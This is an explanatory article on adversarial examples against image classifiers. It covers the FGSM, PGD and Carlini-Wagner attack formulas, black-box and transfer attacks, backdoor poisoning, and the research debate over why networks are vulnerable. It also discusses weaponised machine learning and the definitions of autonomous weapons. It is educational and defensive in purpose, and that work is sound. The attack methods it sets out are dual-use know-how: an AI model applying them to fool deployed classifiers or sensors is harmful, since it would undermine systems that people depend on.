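# Adversarial examples and the weaponisation of machine learning

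## Attacks on machine learning and attacks with it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known examples, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it a different label. Weaponising machine learning means using it to do harm, for instance to guide an armed drone, break into computers or help design a weapon. Introductions to AI safety usually mention both topics, though adversarial examples are attacks on a model, while weaponisation uses a model to carry out an attack.

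The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against models posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Most of this research relies on a few ideas about how a model learns, which can be explained with one image classifier.

### What an image classifier computes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier of road signs might take a photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the input is 150,528 numbers. The output is one number per category, such as 0.97 for "stop", 0.02 for "give way" and 0.01 for "speed limit". These outputs add up to 1, and the program reports the category with the highest. A neural network computes the output from the input through layers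 of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step after each layer (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The numbers the network multiplies by are its parameters. A network may have millions of them, and nobody writes them by hand.

Training finds the network's parameters. The developer starts with random parameters and photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, a formula called the loss uses the network's output to calculate a single number that measures how wrong the answer was. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the output for the correct category. For a picture of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.03 if the network gives "stop" 0.97 and about 4.6 if it gives "stop" 0.01.

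The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope states how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly while all the others stayed put. Training moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. After many thousands of such steps, over many photographs, the loss has usually fallen a long way. The loss also depends on the pixels, so an attacker can hold the parameters fixed and compute a slope for each pixel instead. Those slopes show which changes to the picture would make the answer worse. Many methods of computing adversarial examples begin with this calculation.

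Developers then measure accuracy on test data, labelled photographs that they kept out of the training. If the classifier gets 98% of 10,000 test photographs right, it will probably do about as well on further photographs from the same source. That figure is an average over photographs that nobody picked to fool the classifier. If an opponent can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the scale of 255, each value has up to 17 possible settings, and a single photograph has up to 17^150,528 near-copies, a number with about 185,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like the original to a person, but the test set contains only one of them. A classifier can therefore score well on the test set even if every photograph in it has a near-copy that the classifier gets wrong, and an opponent who can search needs to find only one such error.

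### Adversarial examples, poisoned data and unfamiliar inputs

NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. Training is over by then and the parameters no longer change, so the attacker modifies only the input. The glossary entry sets no limit on the size of the modification, although elsewhere in the same document NIST describes adversarial examples as similar to the original. Researchers like small changes partly because they leave the right answer clear. A picture of a stop sign that differs from the original by a few brightness steps still shows a stop sign, so any other label is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may not need to hide the changes. The early cases that NIST lists include attacks from 2004 on spam filters, which spammers could defeat by adding harmless words that any reader could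 see.

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by inserting or altering some of the training data. If someone adds a few hundred photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit", the model will learn the error during ordinary training and may then fail on photographs that no one has altered. In one variety, the backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark, such as a small white square, to some of the training pictures so that the model associates it with a chosen label. The model behaves normally until the attacker puts the same mark on an input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

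Models can also fail without an attacker when an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data they were trained on. Examples include a sign half covered in snow, a sign from another country, or a picture from a new kind of camera. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this as a general weakness of machine learning. Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern machine-learning systems. A deployed system may always meet a situation that makes it fail in a way nobody has seen before.

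A classifier may mislabel both a snow-covered sign and one that an attacker has altered, but the two cases are kept separate mainly because their remedies work differently. For snow, a developer can photograph signs in winter, train on the pictures and estimate how often it snows. An attacker, unlike the weather, may well study the improved model and look for remaining errors, so a failure rate measured before an attack is a poor guide to the rate during it. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that don't involve an adversary.

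### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A classifier can be judged secure only against a specified attacker. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can do.

NIST sorts attackers' aims by the property under attack: availability (the system becomes slow or useless to others), integrity (it gives wrong answers that suit the attacker) and privacy (it leaks its training data or details of its design). Adversarial examples chiefly threaten integrity. An attack on the sign classifier may be targeted, where the attacker needs the stop sign to be labelled "speed limit", or untargeted, where any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier because more outcomes count as success.

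Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters and can compute the pixel slopes directly. The main reason for making this strong assumption, according to NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst case. The assumption also holds for any model whose developer has published the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers, as a customer of an online service can. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. Many attacks, called "gray-box", lie in between; the attacker may know the network's design, for example, but not its parameters. Keeping the parameters secret gives less protection than one might expect because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one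 model to fool another. An attacker can build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and try the result on the real system.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker can change, physically or digitally. Someone who can edit the image file may alter every pixel, within a perturbation budget, written ε, that limits the size of the change. An attacker standing beside the road can put stickers on a sign but cannot control the camera, the light or the distance. A defence that works against one of these attackers may fail against the other, so a claim of robustness is hard to evaluate if it omits the threat model. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. NIST reports that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and warns that many defences rest on the observation that they seem to work.

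### Weaponisation, dual use and autonomous weapons

The training procedure above would produce a component for a weapon if the photographs of road signs were replaced with pictures of armoured vehicles, with no change to the code. Technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses is called dual-use, and much of machine learning fits this description. Weaponisation means putting such technology to harmful use. It need not involve anything that looks like a weapon, as when a criminal uses a language model to write malicious software.

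"Autonomous weapon system" is a much narrower term, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and that a match with a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

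This definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it but uses no machine learning, and some of the gun systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship meet it too. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that helps commanders decide. So autonomous weapons and weaponised machine learning overlap only in part. A program that uses machine learning to propose targets to an officer can contribute to many deaths without being an autonomous weapon.

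Governments have moved towards a similar description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covered combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It included weapons whose target parameters had been set by a person and weapons used only against objects. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said the group understood its characterisation to depend on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. On that reading, a manufacturer could not exclude a drone from the category by describing it as a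 remotely piloted aircraft with an autonomous mode for emergencies.

### One drone as instrument and as target

A drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a classifier trained on pictures of tanks. It circles over an area and dives when the classifier's output for "tank" passes a threshold. The soldiers who launched it are using machine learning to attack, but a tank crew below could attack the classifier itself. If a painted pattern or a net brings the output below the threshold, the drone flies on. Armies have always practised deception, and in that respect an adversarial example against a military sensor is a new form of camouflage.

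In this literature, "attack" carries no moral judgement. The tank crew attack a model to survive, and a person who wears patterned glasses to evade facial recognition attacks one to protect their privacy. The same technique could do terrible harm if an enemy painted the roof of a bus so that the drone's classifier labelled it a tank.

Sometimes machine learning is both the tool and the target of an attack. At a conference on spam in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could use one learning spam filter to find which words to add to a message to get it past another.

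### Accident and misuse, safety and security

Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish accidents, where nobody intends the harm, from misuse, where someone uses an AI system to cause harm deliberately. Two versions of the drone story fit this distinction easily. It is an accident if the drone destroys a tractor because its training pictures included no farm machinery. If an armed group retrains the classifier on buses and releases the drone over a town, that is misuse, even though every component may have worked perfectly.

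The painted bus is harder to categorise. The soldiers who launched the drone did not intend the strike, so from their side it looks like an accident. But the enemy who applied the paint did intend it, and used someone else's machine to carry it out. By the definition, this is misuse. Controlling who may operate the system, the usual precaution against misuse, would not have prevented it, but a classifier that withstood the paint might have.

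Authors also draw the line between "AI safety" and "AI security" in different places. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. They define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch random errors, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, which Bob recomputes on arrival. This fails against an intelligent eavesdropper, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect such changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Test accuracy has much the same limitation as the checksum, because it measures errors that arise by chance and an opponent can work around it.

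By this criterion adversarial examples belong to security, but many researchers classify them under safety. CSET describes AI safety as technical work on unintended behaviour, which seems close to the definition that Lin and colleagues prefer, yet one of the briefs in its safety series is about adversarial examples. CSET divides the field into robustness (safe operation in unfamiliar settings), assurance (people can analyse and understand the system) and specification (the system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions), and puts adversarial examples under robustness. Usage has also shifted. As Lin and colleagues recount, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a separate but closely related field, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counted the prevention of malicious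 use as part of safety.

Intent is probably the most useful way to separate safety from security, because developers need to know whether to prepare for chance or for an opponent. But this distinction leaves out weaponisation. When a drone kills exactly the people its owner wanted to kill, the outcome is intended, and nobody has attacked the drone's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security problem in their discussion, but their formal definition is about protecting the system from attackers and does not mention protecting other people from the system's owner.

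## How an adversarial example is computed

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can search for the change to a photograph that raises the loss the most. Let x be the original picture, with each colour value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, y its correct label, and δ (delta) the list of changes to the colour values. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

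Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. Every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on this problem and treats earlier attacks as attempts to solve it. These attacks find only approximate solutions, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks and no practical method is sure to find the highest.

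### Measuring the size of a change

The meaning of the budget depends on how the attacker measures ‖δ‖. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

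Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. Suppose an attacker shifts all 150,528 values of the road-sign photograph by 8 steps out of 255. The L∞ size is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 size is about 12.2. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L∞ size is 1 and the L2 size is about 1.7. The single-pixel change is therefore about 32 times larger by L∞ but about seven times smaller by L2. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. For example, moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel may change thousands of values substantially, but hardly anyone would notice.

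### From spam filters to neural networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. Many papers date it to 2014, when the image results became widely known, but *Wild Patterns* calls this a misconception. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. An attacker who knows or can guess the weights can bring the total below the spam threshold with a few well-chosen words and keep the message readable.

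Finding the best changes is harder when the classifier is not linear. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) solved this with gradients in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only add keywords, up to a fixed number. Their algorithm computed how the detector's score would change with each count, moved the counts in the direction that lowered the score, and pulled the result back if it passed the limit. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, this work gave the first evidence that non-linear malware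 detectors were vulnerable too.

Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant in these experiments because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files. With slopes close to zero, the search stopped after a few steps and missed adversarial examples that existed. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew each file towards the legitimate ones, which gave the search a direction to follow, and it evaded the networks far more often. The researchers also tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, where it altered a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7, although the result looked only faintly like a 7.

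Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found them for the best image classifiers of the time. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image, measured by L2, that would make the classifier assign that label. The smallest change cannot generally be found exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

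The method worked on every network and picture tested. In one demonstration, small changes to a varied set of photographs made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the period, label all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps out of 255. On pictures of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hard for a person to read still left a classifier right 51% of the time. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

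### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS needs many rounds of calculation for each picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one round is often enough. Its reasoning starts from a linear classifier.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values by a weight and adds up the products. A score above zero means "speed limit" and a score below zero means "stop". Every weight has magnitude 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each value by at most 0.007. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds 0.007 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.007 wherever it is negative. Each of these changes contributes 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007. Together they contribute

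150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 10.5

If the attacker picks the directions by tossing a coin for each value, about half the contributions are negative and nearly all of the effect cancels out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.03

The two changes are the same size under both L∞ and L2, but the aligned one moves the score almost 400 times as far. A common formula for converting such a score s into a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If a stop sign starts at a score of −5, the classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.7%. The random change leaves that probability at 0.7%, while the aligned change raises it to 99.6%. In general, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the aligned change moves the score by ε·m·n, so the same ε moves the score further for a larger picture.

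A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel can take its place. For small changes, the loss behaves roughly as if it were linear with those slopes as weights. (Whether this near-linearity is also the reason that adversarial examples exist is a separate and disputed matter.) The fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM, follows directly:

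x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker first runs the picture through the network and computes the loss for the correct label. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then works backwards through the layers and computes the slope of the loss for every colour value in one pass (∇ₓL is the list of these slopes). The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. Finally, the attacker multiplies these signs by ε, adds the result to the picture, and sets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

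An L∞ limit caps the change to each value separately, so changing one value by less does not allow a larger change to another. The best move on a linear function is therefore to change every value by the maximum, which requires only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes. An L2 limit caps the combined change, so the attacker does better to make larger changes where the slopes are steeper. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for that case, which keeps the slopes and divides them all by their combined L2 size.

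Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with what is now the standard picture of an adversarial example. They applied one FGSM step with ε = 0.007 to a photograph of a panda to attack GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. After GoogLeNet rescales the colour values, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon. Surveys including *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) have reprinted the picture.

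Error rates over whole test sets are better evidence than one photograph. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a simple linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the test pictures and a neural network to misclassify 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but these pictures are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

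FGSM also has a clear weakness, because it measures the slopes at the original picture and then makes one large move, although the slopes may be different further along. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites an experiment on ImageNet in which the error rate under FGSM stayed around 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. The sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference, probably because most of the extra distance was in directions that no longer helped.

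### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and measure the slopes again after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack for testing classifiers. Its update rule is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

where x_t is the picture after t steps, α is the length of a step, and Π stands for projection, which moves the picture to the nearest point within the budget. (Because the attacker wants a larger loss, the steps actually climb; the name comes from the descent used in training.) Under an L∞ limit, projection simply cuts off each value separately. Take a colour value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, all on the scale of 255. The value may end anywhere from 112 to 128. After four upward steps it reaches 128; a fifth would take it to 130, and projection returns it to 128. If the slope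 at that pixel then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 126. FGSM has no way to make such a correction.

A search that only ever increases the loss can stop at a minor peak. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the search from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the loss was similar at each. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks could exist. When PGD fails on a picture, that is good evidence that other gradient attacks would fail too, but it does not prove that the picture has no adversarial version.

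The extra steps matter most against networks that are hard to fool. One network in the paper was trained to resist attack and tested on small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. PGD remains in everyday use. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), for example, generated their training attacks in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* with ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

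### Targeted attacks and Carlini and Wagner's method

The formulas so far describe untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t, computes the loss as if t were the right answer, and moves the picture so as to make that loss smaller:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The same substitution works in PGD. A targeted attack is harder for some target labels than for others, since a classifier may confuse a stop sign with a no-entry sign more easily than with a green light. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

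Their own attack returns to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They designed it to test a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. In its L2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small, and the function f measures how far the picture is from being labelled t. The constant c sets their relative weight.

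Most of the improvement came from the choice of f. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, and a final formula converts the logits into outputs that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner compared the logits directly. If "stop" has a logit of 9 and the target "speed limit" has 4, then f is 5, and it falls to zero when the target draws level with its strongest rival. In symbols, with Z_i for the logit of label i:

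f(x′) = max( max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t , −κ )

When κ (kappa) is zero, the attack stops raising the target class's score once it equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin, which takes a bigger change to the input but makes the model more confident in its error.

They tried seven versions of f, and the best was about three times as good as the worst, which was the ordinary training loss that earlier attacks had mostly used. They found that the slope of this loss was around one millionth near the original picture and around one half near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, when the search moved quickly towards the target label and did too little to limit the size of the change. The logits change much more evenly along the way, so one value of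 c can work for the entire search. The attacker chooses c by repeatedly narrowing the range and keeping the smallest value that succeeds.

Two further steps make the result a valid picture. Carlini and Wagner replaced each colour value with the formula ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w, which can be any number, so the search never has to cut off values at the edge of the range. Then they rounded every value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which rarely matters when the changes are large but can undo a very small one. When rounding undid an attack, they restored it with a further search that changed one pixel value at a time. In an extreme case, they made an ImageNet classifier mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value, a difference of one brightness step.

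When comparing the versions of f, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 steps for each, whereas FGSM takes a single step. The extra computation makes sense for judging how robust a network is, because a network that survives a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

### Attacks without the parameters

A black-box attacker cannot compute the slopes directly but, as Biggio and Roli point out, still knows a lot about the system. The attacker can usually tell from the system's purpose what kind of data its developers trained it on, and with an image classifier also knows that the inputs are pixels. The attacker can then either query the system or build a copy of it.

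Attacks by query depend on what the system returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can alter the picture slightly, submit it again and see whether the score for the correct label fell. Estimating one full set of slopes by altering each colour value separately would take 150,528 queries, so practical attacks alter many values at once and accept a rougher estimate. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Either way, the attacker may have to submit many similar pictures, which the operator of an online service might notice.

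A transfer attack avoids most or all of these queries, because the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and submits only the finished example. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013 with the PDF detector. They trained a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, and the attack succeeded only slightly less often than one made with full knowledge of the detector. To test whether the two models need to share any training data, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained networks on each half. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the same changes by roughly 60%, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength caused errors on 2.7% of pictures.

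Transfer between large modern classifiers varies greatly with the attack method. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255. For most methods, they computed the attacks on the network ResNet-50. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on ResNet-50 itself, which is a white-box test, and on four other networks. Like ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

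| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| L2T, untargeted | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| L2T, targeted | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |
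| OPS, untargeted | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Iterated FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. It fools ResNet-50 nearly every time, but its examples transfer to other networks less well than those made in a single step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the repeated small steps exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. Momentum reduces this problem by adding a fraction of the earlier slopes to the new ones at each step, so the search follows directions that persist. L2T computes the slopes on altered copies of the picture and chooses the combination of alterations again at each step. OPS, the most successful attack of this kind in the review, combines such alterations with random disturbances.

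Attacking several substitutes together also helps. When Wang and colleagues computed the momentum attack on four convolutional networks at once, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin. Targeted attacks remain harder to transfer, because a second network must make the same mistake, not just any mistake. L2T's success rate on ViT fell by more than twenty percentage points when it had to produce a chosen label, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of ten. Some methods designed for targeted attacks did far worse, including one that succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but 0.9% of the time on ViT.

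These rates probably overstate the danger from invisible changes, because the budget of 16/255 is twice the one Huang and colleagues used for small photographs and four times the one they used for ImageNet. Still, the best methods succeed often enough that an operator cannot rely on keeping an ordinary classifier's parameters secret for protection.

Wang and colleagues also found that many published comparisons between transfer attacks were misleading. Some researchers left out strong earlier methods, which made new attacks look like progress when they were not. For instance, an attack called VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across the networks and defences in the review, while two later attacks of the same type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Attacks that transform the picture were sometimes compared only with attacks that refine the gradient, which generally transfer less well.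 Several studies tested pictures with fractional colour values that ordinary image files cannot hold, although a real attacker would normally have to save the picture and submit the file. Differences in computation also distort the comparisons, since many recent attacks gain their advantage by calculating gradients on many copies of the picture at every step.

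## Why small changes fool neural networks

The attacks described so far work on almost any network trained in the ordinary way, and researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the network's arithmetic is close to linear. Another is that the training data contain faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The newest is based on how a network stores more concepts than it has room for. The answer matters for defence because better training might remove a defect, but a network that has to give up useful patterns will probably lose some accuracy.

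### Networks that are too linear

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes fool neural networks because the networks behave almost linearly. Developers choose nearly linear components because they make a network easier to train, but in a nearly linear function many tiny changes add up, as in the example with 150,528 colour values. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

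If they are right, the direction of a change should matter more than the exact point it reaches, and wrong answers should fill broad regions around a picture. To check, they altered an image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starting points. The group misclassified 87.9% of examples designed to fool only one of the twelve, so the quirks of individual networks cannot be the main cause.

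The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If every network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, different networks should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, both erred, they chose the same wrong label 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

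*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of the input space, and their slopes change only at the borders. If the linear account were strictly true, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict version but not a looser one, because a function can change slope many times and still rise steadily. One-step attacks would rarely work if the changes in slope usually cancelled the rise.

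The linearity explanation has two further problems. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The explanation also doesn't account for why training produces steep slopes in directions that look like noise to a person.

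### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that the slopes are steep in those directions because the directions help to classify ordinary photographs. Their theory defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

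E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label, on average, after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature has an average score of 0.8, where a positive score points to the correct label. If an attacker can lower that score by at most 0.1, it stays at 0.7 or above, so the feature is robust. If a second feature averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, its score falls to −0.2 and it points to the wrong label. The second feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalise the network for relying on that feature.

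To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. After training an ordinary network, they picked a target label for each training picture and used PGD to alter the picture slightly so that the network assigned it that label. They replaced the correct label with the target, so a barely altered photograph of a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

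| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, every class shifted to another | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible content of its training pictures consistently points to the wrong answer. If every picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a network that learned the shapes of cats would call a real cat a dog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

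In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered the data instead. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training to build a new training picture for each original one, altering an unrelated photograph until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. The new picture should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary network trained on these pictures kept 48.2% accuracy under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, against 4.5% for one trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy without an attack was lower, at 85.4% against 95.3%. When they built the pictures using a non-robust network, accuracy under attack was below 1%. The networks tested were all trained in the ordinary way, so the data must contribute to the vulnerability.

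The features account explains transfer too, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those pictures.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Several researchers repeated and extended this work in the online journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes might carry faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label pictures, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from this leakage. After training on the shifted-label pictures, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust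 features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted-label case.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples by moving a picture, at each step, towards the wrong label for one network while keeping it correctly labelled for ten others. The results fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Examples made with standard projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples with shifted labels learned nothing useful, scoring 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for standard PGD.

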